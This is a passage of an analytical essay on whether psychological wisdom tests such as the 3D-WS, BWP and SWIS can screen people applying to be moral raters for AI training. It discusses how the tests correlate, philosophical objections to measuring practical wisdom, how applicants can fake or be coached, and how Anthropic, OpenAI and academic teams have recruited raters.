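| 3D-WS | .26 | .58 | .25 |
| SAWS | | .50 | .23 |
| ASTI | | | .30 |

All six correlations are positive and statistically significant, but most are low for tests meant to measure the same trait. The only two above .30 involve the ASTI. Tests that use the same method don't necessarily agree. The 3D-WS correlates about as weakly with the SAWS, another questionnaire, as with the BWP, a performance measure. Glück and Weststrate also cite a correlation of only .27 between two performance measures, the BWP and the Bremen Wisdom Paradigm, its counterpart for personal wisdom.

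Even subscales with similar names can disagree. The SAWS subscale for "reminiscence and reflectiveness" correlated at −.16 with the reflective dimension of the 3D-WS. The SAWS items cover how often people think about their past and whether it helps them deal with the present. Most of the 3D-WS items are about whether people question their own part in their difficulties and consider other points of view. Someone who often goes over an old grievance could score high on the SAWS subscale and low on the 3D-WS dimension.

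Measurement error explains little of the disagreement. Correcting for the reliabilities of the 3D-WS and the BWP raises their correlation only from .25 to about .29 (.25 / √(.86 × .85)). The sample may also have lowered the correlations. Only about 10% of the people invited into the comparison group agreed to take part, and Glück and colleagues suspect that these volunteers were more interested in difficult life matters than most people. If few unwise people took part, the scores would vary less and the correlations would shrink. But Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, put the usual correlation between wisdom tests at .20 to .40, so the Austrian results are fairly typical.

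The SWIS agrees no better with the general questionnaires. Glück and Weststrate list correlations for two of its five aspects. Intellectual humility correlated at .35 with the SAWS, .15 with the 3D-WS and .03 with the ASTI. Awareness of change and multiple outcomes correlated with the same three questionnaires at .30, .14 and .17.

Glück and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on the subscales and the BWP criteria. They had used the tests' content to distinguish personal wisdom, general wisdom and "other-related" wisdom, which is a caring concern for other people. The analysis produced three factors, but these largely matched the tests rather than the three kinds of wisdom: one for the SAWS, one for the 3D-WS and one for the BWP. Exceptions included the ASTI, which loaded on all three factors, and the openness subscale of the SAWS, which loaded more strongly on the 3D-WS factor (.68) than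 on the SAWS factor (.41). The factors correlated with each other at .11 to .17, so no two share more than 3% of their variance.

The study also produced the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale, whose name might attract a developer. It consists of the 20 items that correlated most strongly with what the three questionnaires have in common, including items about feeling at one with nature and not worrying about other people's opinions. The scale correlated at only .21 with the BWP, and Glück and colleagues recommend it for now only for studies whose main topic is not wisdom.

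### Which applicants would pass

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 applicants for 100 places and admits the top tenth on one test. If scores on two tests follow a bell curve, the proportion of one test's top tenth that the other would also choose is

overlap = P(X > 1.28 and Y > 1.28) / .10,

where X and Y are a person's scores on the two tests in standard deviations from the mean, and 1.28 is the cut-off for the top tenth. At a correlation of .25, the probability in the numerator is about .019, so the overlap is 19%.

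| Tests compared | r | Overlap of the top tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated tests | 0 | 10% |
| 3D-WS and BWP | .25 | 19% |
| ASTI and BWP | .30 | 22% |
| 3D-WS and ASTI | .58 | 38% |
| 3D-WS taken twice, ten months apart | .85 | 62% |

If the developer replaced the BWP with the 3D-WS, about 81 of the 100 successful applicants would lose their places. Requiring a top-tenth score on both tests would leave only 19 people, and the developer would need more than 5,000 applicants to fill 100 places. These 19 would be a safer choice only if both tests measure good judgment to some extent.

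### Why the scores differ

Glück and Weststrate think the tests differ more than the ideas behind them. When coders scored the same interviews about difficult life events according to four conceptions of wisdom, the scores correlated at .70 to .80. All four scores also correlated above .60 with the ratings of untrained students who used their own idea of wisdom. This is good evidence that the conceptions overlap, but it may exaggerate how much, because everyone read the same transcripts and an articulate, likable narrator may impress readers whichever conception they use. The result also doesn't help a developer whose applicants have taken different tests.

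Glück and Weststrate compare wisdom researchers to the blind men in an Indian story who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. On this view, low correlations between wisdom tests don't count against them, because each test may measure a different part of wisdom.

The correlation of .25 between the 3D-WS and the BWP fits this view, but it also fits a less favorable one. If good judgment is a single quality and is all the two tests have in common, then by the rule for factor loadings, their correlations with it must multiply to .25. Both could be .50, or one could be .80 and the other only .31. If the tests also share something else, such as a bias toward educated people, these correlations could be even lower. But if each test measures a different part of good judgment, and the two parts make up the whole, each could correlate with it at √((1 + .25)/2) ≈ .79. In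 that case, the developer should give both tests and add the scores. The correlation alone doesn't show which of these is true.

Dong and colleagues offer another explanation. A performance measure gives people a hard problem and probably shows the best they can do, as judged by others. A self-report scale covers their usual thoughts and feelings, as they experience them. Scores on the two might differ because people's best performance reveals little about what they usually do. A developer needs to know how an applicant usually judges other people's problems, and neither kind of measure quite shows this. The BWP concerns other people's problems but shows a person's best judgment, while the 3D-WS and the SWIS concern what people usually do, but mostly in their own lives.

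*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* is a meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues that pools published and unpublished correlations from earlier studies between eight wisdom tests and other variables. These variables included age (68 articles and projects), well-being (44), personality (41) and intelligence (16). Both families of test correlated with openness to experience and with well-being. These results show what kind of people score highly. The researchers chose the variables that wisdom research had studied most, which did not include the quality of people's decisions.

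### Swartwood's argument

The philosopher Jason Swartwood, in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), argues that this gap is probably permanent. His subject is practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the Greek term philosophers take from Aristotle. He defines it as the understanding that enables a person to make reliably excellent decisions about how to live. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can be confident that a test measures a high-level achievement, or a component of one, only if the test is tied to clear and representative success conditions.
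2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement.
3. A person succeeds at it by working out the right thing to do in a given case, all things considered and not just for the sake of one goal.
4. A test therefore deserves our trust as a measure of practical wisdom only if it is tied to clear success conditions for decisions of this kind.
5. Existing wisdom tests are not tied to any.

It follows that we cannot be confident that they measure practical wisdom.

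The support for the first premise comes from chess and teaching. Chess experts reliably beat strong opponents, and the Elo rating turns tournament results into a number, so researchers can check any theory about what makes a good player against those results. Early studies found that experts didn't think further ahead than novices, although that had seemed a likely explanation for their skill. Memory for positions correlated weakly at best with playing strength. A task in which players choose the best move correlated with it much more strongly. Researchers had worked out the best moves from the games of experts, whom they had identified by their results.

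Teaching has a less obvious goal, but researchers can measure how much students learn. Researchers in one large American study combined information about teachers and students with classroom observations and student evaluations, then followed more than 3,000 teachers with randomly assigned students. The combined measure predicted the students' achievement. Observers' ratings of good practice, such as engaging students and giving useful feedback, did not correlate significantly with learning gains on their own. Swartwood cites two education researchers who attribute this to context, since the same critical remark may help one student and discourage another.

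To show what happens without success conditions, he invents Mess, a game played with a chess board and pieces but no checkmate. The winner is the player whose moves form the more coherent and beautiful strategy. Everyone agrees that some strategies are better than others, but they disagree widely about which. People might suspect that experience or a good memory makes someone better at Mess, but they couldn't test this because they couldn't tell who had won.

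Swartwood thinks that living well is like Mess in this respect. In one of his cases, a teacher named Maryam suspects that her friend's three-year-old son is autistic. An early assessment could help the boy a great deal, but the friend distrusts psychologists and has made clear she doesn't want Maryam's opinion. Some answers to whether Maryam should speak are better than others, but no simple rule identifies them. A rule like "Do whatever is best for society", for example, hardly helps her decide.

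He then applies the fifth premise to three of the tests. A clever student who has taken a course in cultural anthropology could give a top-scoring BWP answer about the 15-year-old who wants to marry, mentioning other cultures and special circumstances, yet have little idea what the girl should do. Two people with identical 3D-WS answers could disagree about Maryam, and the compassion the scale rewards could lead a doctor to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient. Huckleberry Finn might reason as the SWIS recommends, considering many perspectives on whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and still wrongly decide to do it because Jim is someone's property.

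Swartwood accepts that the tests may measure prerequisites of practical wisdom. A wise person will probably care about others and consider their perspectives, but many unwise people do too, so measuring these traits isn't enough to identify wise people. Similarly, a quiz on the rules of chess can't identify expert players, because beginners know the rules too.

The argument applies directly to moral raters, because someone who rates how acceptable it was for Rosa to tell her father is making an all-things-considered judgment about a particular act, and with fewer facts than Maryam has. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Swartwood sometimes draws. He writes that the tests do not measure practical wisdom, but his premises show only that nobody has good reason to think they do. If researchers found a way to check, they might find that attention to uncertainty predicts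 good decisions.

The first premise may also set a higher standard than a developer needs. Swartwood himself considers it settled that a culture's endorsement doesn't make slavery wise, and that one shouldn't yell at a partner for calmly raising a concern about money. Researchers could check a wisdom test against a large set of such clear cases. At best, this would identify people with poor judgment, but it wouldn't separate good judgment from excellent judgment. The closest check so far is Brienza and colleagues' fishing game, in which SWIS scores were only weakly related to people's choices.

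### Reputation and well-being as criteria

Wisdom researchers could reply that they do have a criterion, because ordinary people can recognize a wise person. In Austria, people nominated as wise scored higher than the comparison group on all four tests. The last two columns show the share of variance in scores that nomination accounted for, before and after Glück and colleagues controlled for education and vocabulary.

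| Test | Nominees' mean | Comparison mean | Variance explained | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTI | 3.35 | 3.07 | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| SAWS | 4.62 | 4.27 | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| BWP | 3.17 | 2.62 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| 3D-WS | 3.82 | 3.60 | 6.3% | 5.9% |

The nominees' lead weakened most on the BWP, where the controls raised the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ) from .014 to .057. The BWP may still detect more than schooling, because the explained variance fell by less than a third, and with only 94 people a modest drop was enough to cross the conventional threshold of .05. The controls may also remove some real differences in wisdom, because wanting to understand life may lead people to study more.

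However, people can have a reputation for wisdom without making good decisions, just as a chess player can be popular with spectators without having a high rating. Carinthians who nominated a parent or an old friend had probably watched that person make decisions over decades and seen the results, which is evidence no test can provide. Others barely knew their nominees, and the study does not separate the two groups. The nominee comparison therefore shows that each test is slightly related to a reputation for wisdom, which may be partly earned.

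Well-being is another possible criterion. If wise people make good decisions about how to live, their lives should tend to go well. According to *Looking Beyond Linear*, Ardelt considers high well-being a core characteristic of very wise people, who keep their inner peace even in hardship. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers behind the meta-analysis write that people who report being wise in daily life have more positive emotions, better relationships and greater life satisfaction. People who do well on performance measures tend to be more interested in personal growth and to see more purpose in life.

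This evidence is weaker than it seems. A cheerful person may rate herself highly on both wisdom and happiness, as the correlations for the 3D-WS and the SD-WISE suggested. Performance measures avoid that problem, but their results are strongest for growth, which Dong and colleagues describe partly as openness to unusual experience. Since several wisdom tests reward openness, some correlation with growth is almost inevitable.

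Doing the right thing can also make a person's life worse. Glück and Weststrate report that when researchers asked people about times they had been wise, some described doing what was morally right even though it harmed them. An employee who loses her job for reporting fraud might score low on life satisfaction for years. A moral rater's happiness also has little to do with the job, since a contented person can judge Rosa carelessly.

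Balance has much the same weakness as a criterion. The balance index rewards giving way, which is not always wise. The psychologist Robert Sternberg proposes a more ambitious version that judges the solution as well as the reasoning. As Glück and Weststrate describe it, a wise solution balances the interests of everyone involved and its short- and long-term consequences, with a common good in mind. It also balances adapting to a situation, changing it and leaving it. This is closer to a success condition than anything in the BWP, but it doesn't specify how much each interest counts, so two people could accept it and still disagree about how much weight Maryam should give to her friend's wishes.

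### Agreement about how to reason

Another reply is that people can agree on what good reasoning looks like without agreeing on the answers. A task force of wisdom researchers formed in 2019 settled on what they call the Common Wisdom Model. As Dong and colleagues summarize it, a wise person considers several perspectives, integrates opposing views, reflects, fits the solution to the problem and has intellectual humility. The model also requires moral aspirations: balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing the truth, and recognizing a shared humanity with outsiders.

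People outside the task force seem to recognize similar qualities. Swartwood notes that, to validate the early performance measure of wise reasoning, Grossmann's group had wisdom researchers and counseling professionals rank people's answers, then compared the rankings with the coders' scores. But experts with similar training may have similar tastes. The task force's agreement is also less complete than it sounds. According to OECS, inconsistent definitions are still a problem, including on whether empathy is part of wisdom. *Wisdom and value orientations* also found that the personal values associated with high scores varied considerably from test to test.

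The research on teaching is Swartwood's best evidence against this reply. Observers looked for practices that most teachers would endorse, but these did not predict how much students learned. Good reasoning habits might similarly fail to predict good judgment. Maryam could admit the limits of her knowledge, imagine how her friend feels, consider several outcomes and look for a compromise. She would still face the hard part of deciding whether the friend's dislike of psychologists should count for much when a child needs help.

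Reasoning habits may still matter despite one disappointing result in teaching. If a moral rater gives Rosa a 1 without noticing that her father was about to lend money on false assumptions, we can criticize the judgment without knowing the right rating. A developer can therefore use agreement about reasoning to catch some bad judgments, but not to decide which of two careful raters is right when one gives Rosa a 2 and the other a 5.

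The moral aspirations in the Common Wisdom Model might help with such cases, but the existing tests measure them poorly. *Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels* criticizes performance measures for neglecting morality. The SWIS gives higher scores to people who want to compromise, but those people can have very different ideas of what is fair.

### Combined models and tests of phronesis

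Glück and Weststrate's model combines earlier theories to explain wise behavior in real life. Its cognitive components include knowledge of life and self-reflection, and its noncognitive components are an exploratory orientation, concern for others and emotion regulation. The noncognitive components determine how far people can use the cognitive ones in a difficult situation. For example, a man who reasons wisely in a psychologist's office may do badly in a family quarrel because he loses his temper.

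Multiplying the scores for the two kinds of component gives a simple picture of such an effect. Suppose one applicant scores 4 on each, and another scores 7 for cognition and 1 for the rest. Both average 4, but the products are 16 and 7. If the model is right, a developer who averaged a BWP score and a compassion score would treat two very different people as equals.

The model can also help identify which components matter most in a moral rater. Glück and Weststrate apply it to situations that are important, difficult, uncertain and emotionally challenging. Judging Rosa is difficult and uncertain, but it probably won't upset someone who has never met her, so the cognitive components may be enough for much of a rater's work. Emotion regulation would matter more for a rater who reads hate speech all day.

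This is a reasonable account of why test scores might differ from behavior, but it doesn't provide the missing criterion. Glück and Weststrate count behavior as wise if it has the right characteristics, even if it turns out badly, just as aggressive behavior is still aggressive when nobody gets hurt. That is fair to people who act well and are unlucky. But one of those characteristics is working toward solutions that maximize a common good, guided by ethical principles. An observer can't tell whether Maryam has done this without first judging what would be good for the boy and his mother. Glück and Weststrate also note that surprisingly few studies have examined how wisdom relates to the way people handle difficult situations in real life.

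Other researchers have started from phronesis itself. Swartwood mentions a 2019 model by Darnell and colleagues that explicitly includes all three features of his definition: what one ought to do, all things considered, in a particular situation. A test based on such a model would at least be designed to measure the right thing. It could describe Maryam's problem, list several things she might do, and ask people to choose the best.

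Such a test would resemble the best-move task in chess, but chess researchers could take their answers from players who had proved their skill by winning. Researchers designing a phronesis test would have to choose the best answers themselves or ask a panel, and critics could then ask how anyone knows that the panel is wise. Swartwood doubts that this problem can be solved, because he thinks no set of rules could tell an unwise person what to do in every situation. He recommends that researchers keep studying practical wisdom without trying to measure it, much as biologists can explain how the platypus evolved though they could not have predicted it.

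Measurement may still be possible without rules, since a panel could judge cases one at a time. The results would be more convincing if panels with different moral outlooks agreed on the answers. A developer could then test people applying to be moral raters on these cases directly, which would greatly reduce the need for a separate wisdom test.

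## Faking and coaching

An applicant's score on a wisdom test can be too high because of self-flattery, faking or coaching. Three applicants might agree with the 3D-WS statement about imagining oneself in other people's place before criticizing them. Ines is flattering herself, because she sincerely believes she does this but her sister would disagree. Tomas is faking, because he knows he rarely does it but needs the work. Priya has been coached, because she would have given a middling answer if she hadn't read on a forum that high scores go to people who claim to see other points of view.

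*The Intelligent Attitude* (Sternberg, 2022) lists lying and self-deception as separate weaknesses of self-report. An applicant who lies on a wisdom screen would probably answer honestly in an anonymous survey, but one who is self-deceived would give the same answer in both. Sternberg adds that the least competent people often consider themselves the most competent. A developer could therefore pick the wrong moral raters even if every applicant answered sincerely.

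### Flattering answers in research

Psychologists look for socially desirable responding with statements so flattering that they are unlikely to be true of anyone. Brienza and colleagues used 20 statements to measure self-deception, such as "I never regret my decisions", and 20 to measure impression management, such as "I never cover up my mistakes". People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and only the most flattering answers earned a point. The average participant earned about 12% of the possible points.

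The table shows how these scores correlated with four self-report wisdom tests in one online sample. About 700 people took the SWIS, and about 240 took each of the others.

| Test | Self-deception | Impression management |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-WS | .36 | .40 |
| ASTI | .23 | .24 |
| SAWS | .17 | .22 |
| SWIS | −.05 | .07 |

Earlier studies found a weaker link between the 3D-WS and socially desirable responding. Ardelt found no significant relation when she introduced the scale, and a 2011 survey of 176 mostly Australian adults found correlations of .20 and .24. With a sample that small, each of those two correlations could easily be off by .14, so they don't clearly contradict the higher ones.

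The 3D-WS did worst, which is surprising because most of its statements are unwise ones, meant to discourage flattering answers. But people can flatter themselves just as well by rejecting a bad quality as by claiming a good one. The scoring may add to the correlation, because both the 3D-WS and the measure of socially desirable responding give the most credit for extreme answers, and people who tend to choose those answers may score high on both.

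These correlations don't prove that anyone was dishonest. A woman who says she never covers up her mistakes may be telling the truth, and wise people may have less to cover up. The correlation with self-deception is harder to reconcile with wisdom, because someone who never regrets a decision has either been very lucky or hasn't thought much about their decisions.

Brienza and colleagues also described the self-serving bias to participants and asked them how prone they were to it and how prone the average American was. People with high scores on the three general questionnaires tended to think they were less prone to the bias than the average American, with correlations from .18 to .25, compared with −.01 for the SWIS. The high scorers may have been right, but people who don't know their own faults would give the same answers.

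If a developer admitted only raters who scored in the top tenth on the 3D-WS, those raters would average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in impression management. This figure is the correlation between the two measures (.40) multiplied by 1.755, which is how many standard deviations above the mean the top tenth of a bell curve averages. With the SWIS, the figure would be about 0.12.

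### Situated items as general self-descriptions

The SWIS might have done better because its statements cover different topics from those on the other questionnaires. Brienza and colleagues checked this by rewriting SWIS-type statements as general self-descriptions, such as looking for ways things might change over time. About 500 Canadian students rated 13 of these from 1 to 6. Their scores correlated at .17 with self-deception and .30 with impression management, much like scores on the older questionnaires.

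The researchers conclude that the advantage of the SWIS comes from asking about one concrete situation and having people reconstruct it first. This is plausible because Lena can admit that she barely considered her colleague's side in one argument about a weekend shift without thinking of herself as an inconsiderate person. If she were asked what she is generally like, the same admission would be a judgment of her character.

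The comparison has some weaknesses. The students answered the general version, while the SWIS figures come from older online workers, and the two versions had different answer scales. The students also took a much shorter measure of socially desirable responding, with only three usable items for impression management. The short measure can't explain the result, because an unreliable measure normally lowers a correlation. Correcting for unreliability widens the gap in impression management to about .39 against .08. Chance is also unlikely, given the sample sizes. The difference between the groups could still explain the result. Randomly assigning the two versions to people from the same group would have ruled this out.

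The compromise aspect of the SWIS did correlate with impression management, though only at .13. Someone trying to seem agreeable would also claim to want a solution for everyone.

### From an anonymous survey to a job application

The SWIS's near-zero correlations come from people who had no reason to fake. Brienza and colleagues reminded participants that their answers were anonymous, and the online workers in this sample were paid $0.50 whatever their score. Under these conditions, the SWIS seems to avoid most of the self-flattery that affects the 3D-WS. But we can't infer that it would resist faking by an applicant who wants to pass.

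A simple model shows why. Let T be the score a person would get by answering honestly, F the amount by which that person would exaggerate if a great deal depended on it, and m the strength of the motive, from 0 to 1. The observed score is

X = T + mF.

Suppose that T has a standard deviation of 1, F has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between the observed score and the tendency to exaggerate is then

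r = 0.5m / √(1 + 0.25m²).

In an anonymous survey, m might be 0.1, which gives a correlation of .05 between test scores and F. If m rises to 1 in a job application, the same people taking the same test would produce a correlation of .45. The top-scoring tenth would then exaggerate more than the typical applicant by nearly 0.8 standard deviations of F, on average.

None of the studies of the four tests described so far included instructions to fake, so we have to guess the size of F for a wisdom test from other questionnaires. In 2006 Birkeland and colleagues pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with other people on personality scales. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness. The pattern varied with the job, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the qualities the work seems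 to require. People applying to be moral raters would think openness and fairness very useful for the job, so they may exaggerate their openness more than the applicants in these studies did.

Even modest exaggeration by applicants would make a cut-off based on research participants too lenient. If a developer set the cut-off so that a quarter of research participants would pass, and applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on average, about 41% of applicants would pass. The developer could raise the cut-off until only a quarter did, but the higher cut-off would still favor applicants who exaggerate a lot over those who exaggerate little.

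The SWIS would be especially easy to fake. All 21 statements describe wise reasoning, so an applicant who gives every one a 5 gets the highest possible score. Brienza and colleagues print the full list. Nobody can check what Lena thought during her argument, or whether the argument took place. She can also raise her score without lying by choosing a more suitable conflict. Knowable Magazine mentions a researcher whose participants talk about anything from shattered relationships to a neighbor's overhanging branch, which makes their stories hard to compare. An applicant who knew this would avoid describing a minor conflict like the one over the branch.

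The 3D-WS and the SD-WISE are slightly harder to fake because they mix wise and unwise statements, so an applicant has to read each one before answering. This helps very little, because few applicants would need help to see that a moral rater should disagree with a statement that divides all people into good and bad.

### An instruction to answer wisely

Wanting to look wise isn't enough to score well on a performance measure. Judith Glück and Paul Baltes showed this in a 2006 experiment that tested whether people would do better on wisdom problems after reading the instruction "try to give a wise response". Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Using the Concept of Wisdom to Enhance the Expression of Wisdom Knowledge* summarizes the experiment.

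Glück and Baltes assigned 318 participants from three age groups to five conditions, or about 64 people per condition if the conditions were equal in size. Three conditions brought the idea of wisdom to mind to different degrees, one brought intelligence to mind, and one was a control.

The instruction had no general effect. It helped people who already had many of the resources that go with wisdom, such as intelligence, openness and rich life experience, but people with few of these resources did worse than they would have without it. Perhaps they dropped their own sensible ideas for something that sounded profound, for example saying that time heals all wounds instead of "I'd ring her aunt".

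This is fairly encouraging for using the BWP to guard against faking. Tomas can claim on a questionnaire that he sees other points of view, but when an interviewer gives him a problem, he has to come up with one. If he has little to offer, trying hard to sound wise may even lower his score.

The experiment also suggests that BWP scores may mean something slightly different in hiring. Applicants who know they are taking a wisdom test will try to give a wise response even if no one tells them to. The gap in scores between people with many resources and people with few should therefore be wider than in ordinary research, where participants aren't told to respond wisely. Scores may also depend more on intelligence and openness, which are among those resources. A developer could not assume that the low correlations with intelligence found in Berlin and Austria would hold among its applicants.

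### Coaching for the Berlin criteria

Telling people to be wise gives them a goal without saying how to reach it. A coach can tell them how, because the Berlin group has published its five criteria. The coach could cover three of them in one sentence: "Mention people's ages and the times they live in, say that others have different values, and admit what you can't know."

The invented answer about the 14-year-old girl in the section on the BWP received a score of 3.8. A coached applicant could add:

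> "I don't know how her parents grew up, and in some families leaving home at fourteen is normal. Staying with her aunt could also make things worse, so I'd ask her again after a month."

If these two sentences raised contextualism, value relativism and uncertainty to 5, the total would be (4.5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4.9. In the Austrian sample, this gain of 1.1 points is about one standard deviation and twice the difference between wisdom nominees and the comparison group. Real coders might give lower scores, but even half that gain would move an applicant past many others.

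Dividing the work among coders could make faking easier, because no coder has to check whether the added sentences fit the rest of the answer. The coder for uncertainty sees an applicant admit that her plan might fail and has no reason to suspect that she says so about everything.

Other short exercises may also work. Evidence-Based Wisdom mentions two that raised wisdom scores in earlier research, imagining traveling the world on a cloud and holding a dialogue with oneself. In its account, such exercises help people use knowledge they already have rather than add to it. Anyone could try them before an interview, and it would be hard to call this cheating, since thinking about other cultures and talking a problem over with oneself are sensible things to do before giving advice.

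### Distance and diaries

Some exercises are meant to make people reason more wisely in their own lives. In three experiments with 693 participants, Grossmann and Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about another person's problem than about their own. For example, they were more aware of the limits of their knowledge and paid more attention to other perspectives and to compromise.

In two of the experiments, the researchers told some people to think about the problem from a distance and others to immerse themselves in it. Distancing eliminated the gap between reasoning about one's own problems and reasoning about other people's. One of these experiments compared adults aged 20 to 40 with adults aged 60 to 80 and found similar effects in both groups.

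Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tested a longer exercise in *Training for Wisdom*. For a month, Canadian adults kept a diary about the most significant experience of each day, some in the first person and others in the third. In the third person, Lena would write "Why did she get so angry about the shift?" instead of "Why did I get so angry about the shift?" A second experiment also included Americans, for a total of 555 participants. The third-person diaries led to wiser reasoning about difficult events with other people.

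This looks more like real improvement than coaching. The exercise doesn't tell people which answers earn points, and the participants practiced on their own experiences over several weeks. The researchers also announced their plans before collecting the data, so they could not pick a favorable result afterwards. But people who practice a way of thinking for a month may also get better at describing themselves as thinking that way. This is a particular risk with the SWIS, because four of its 21 statements are about looking at the conflict as an outsider would, which is nearly a description of the exercise. To tell real improvement from better self-description, a researcher would need evidence from outside the test, such as how the other person in a quarrel remembers it.

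Moral raters may not need the exercise at all. Rosa's problem isn't their own, so they already have much of the distance that the exercise provides. Lena might keep a diary for a month, reason much better about her own conflicts, and honestly earn a higher score on the SWIS, but still rate Rosa exactly as she would have before.

### Help from a language model

An applicant who takes the written BWP at home can paste the problem and the five criteria into a language model and ask for an answer that sounds like it came from a thoughtful person. The models that Stavropoulos and colleagues tested were already good at recognizing humility, perspective-taking and compromise in other people's writing, so they can presumably also write answers that contain them. If so, the BWP loses its main protection against faking, which is that applicants have to come up with their own ideas.

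Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize medical abstracts. The sample was small, and summarizing is a task that lends itself to copying and pasting. But models are much better now, and people would have a stronger reason to use one on a test that determines who gets months of work.

To find out how serious the problem is for its own test, a developer could have several models take it, mix their answers with transcripts from people, and give them all to coders who don't know which are which. If the models' answers scored 5 or 6 while most applicants scored about 3, an unsupervised written version would mainly identify the applicants who had used a model.

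An applicant who uses a model to pass the screen could do more damage than an ordinary faker like Tomas, who exaggerates his patience but still judges Rosa himself. This applicant may also use a model to rate the items, and the developer would then be paying for a model's moral judgments while believing they came from an unusually wise person.

The table compares the tests. Except for the correlations, its entries are judgments based on how each test works, because no study has compared all four in hiring.

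| Test | Sincere self-flattery | Deliberate faking | Coaching or a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWP, live interview | Little effect on the score | Difficult without good ideas | Coaching could help a good deal |
| BWP, written at home | Little effect on the score | Difficult without help | A model could write the whole answer |
| 3D-WS | Correlations of .36 and .40 | Easy | Hardly necessary |
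| SD-WISE | Probably similar to other general questionnaires | Easy | Hardly necessary |
| SWIS | Near zero in anonymous research | Very easy | Hardly necessary |

### Possible countermeasures

A questionnaire is harder to fake if applicants must choose between statements that sound equally good. For instance, they might have to say whether "I remain calm under pressure" or "I enjoy being exposed to diverse viewpoints" describes them better, so they cannot claim both.

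This creates a scoring problem. If applicants ranked statements from the six SD-WISE subscales, with 6 points for the best description and 1 for the worst, everyone would get 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 points. The ranking would show whether Tomas is calmer than he is tolerant, but not whether he is wiser than Ines. A developer could instead pair each wise statement with one that has nothing to do with wisdom, such as "I finish what I start". The two would have to be equally attractive to applicants for this particular job, since Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants adapt their answers to the job. None of the four tests uses this format, so the developer would have to build and validate a new test. The format also wouldn't do much about Ines, who would sincerely choose the wise statement.

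Statements with a less obvious answer might help. Sternberg gives an example from a preliminary questionnaire on attitudes to using one's intelligence, in which people lose points for agreeing that they have an intuitive sense of right and wrong that they can trust in almost any situation. Applicants for a job judging moral questions would probably agree with that statement. But it would stop working once someone posted the answer online, and it penalizes people whose intuitions really are good. Sternberg says that validation of the questionnaire has only just started.

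A developer could also include a measure of socially desirable responding, and either reject applicants who score too high or lower their wisdom scores. Answering 40 statements takes only a few minutes. But this would also penalize people who really don't cover up their mistakes, who are exactly the people a developer should want. If the measure picked up only self-flattery, correcting for it should bring people's descriptions of themselves closer to how their friends describe them. A developer would have to check that before rejecting anybody. Applicants can fake this measure too, once they learn that occasionally admitting regret makes them look honest.

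For the BWP, a live interview is the most obvious protection against answers written by language models. It works best in person, because an applicant on a video call can read from another window. At a guess of ten minutes per problem, asking 1,000 applicants about three problems would take 500 hours, not counting coding. In the standard interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same question and lets them talk, so a well-prepared applicant can still recite an answer. Follow-up questions such as "What would make you change your mind?" would expose some recitation, but they would change the test, so the developer would have to measure the coders' agreement again.

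Using new problems for every round of hiring would prevent applicants from memorizing answers, but they could still be coached in the scoring criteria, since a remark about different values fits almost any family quarrel. New problems may also measure something different from the old ones, as the suicide problem seemed to in Berlin. An applicant could then pass in March and fail in June only because the problems had changed. To prevent this, the developer would have to test each new problem on people who had also answered the old ones, and pay them enough that they didn't post the problems online.

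## How moral raters for AI are recruited now

Developers and research teams already screen moral raters, mostly by checking whether applicants write well, work reliably or agree with the people running the project. The most detailed accounts published by developers date from 2022 and 2023.

### Four projects from 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference data, records of which of two replies a person prefers. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. They were acting as moral raters in these conversations, and Anthropic largely let them decide what counted as harmful.

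The company invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. About 20 of them produced some 80% of the data. The researchers judged these prolific workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who write well are also better judges of replies. The researchers chose not to filter by agreement, hoping that a varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

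Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. With two replies to choose from, chance gives about 50%, so kappa is (.63 − .50) / .50 = .26. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness, since the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, but the researchers' own choices aren't a standard of good judgment.

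Even so, a model trained on these choices picked the better reply in 86% of comparisons in a separate test that Anthropic compiled, while people averaged 75%. But even tens of thousands of comparisons would not cancel out a moral bias that most of those 20 people shared.

OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its researchers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers labeled texts for sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political material, and checked how closely applicants' labels matched their own. They also checked agreement on which replies were best, and asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The aim was to hire people who notice sensitive content, but an applicant could also fail by noticing an insult and considering it harmless.

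Academic teams put more effort into training. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) had raters label the moral concerns expressed in 16,123 Reddit comments, using categories from Moral Foundations Theory such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. The team trained 27 undergraduates for two months with lectures, readings, discussions and practice labeling, then kept five for the rest of the work based on their reliability and commitment.

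Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) hired 186 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States for *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. Each worker first had to answer at least six of seven questions correctly about Moral Foundations Theory and the task format, then complete a trial round with feedback. The test checked whether applicants understood the definitions, so someone with poor moral judgment could still pass it.

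Ziems and colleagues had workers read a question and a chatbot's reply, then write a rule that explained what was right or wrong about the reply. The workers also reported their politics and completed a moral values questionnaire, so that other researchers could see whose views the rules represent.

### Two projects since 2025

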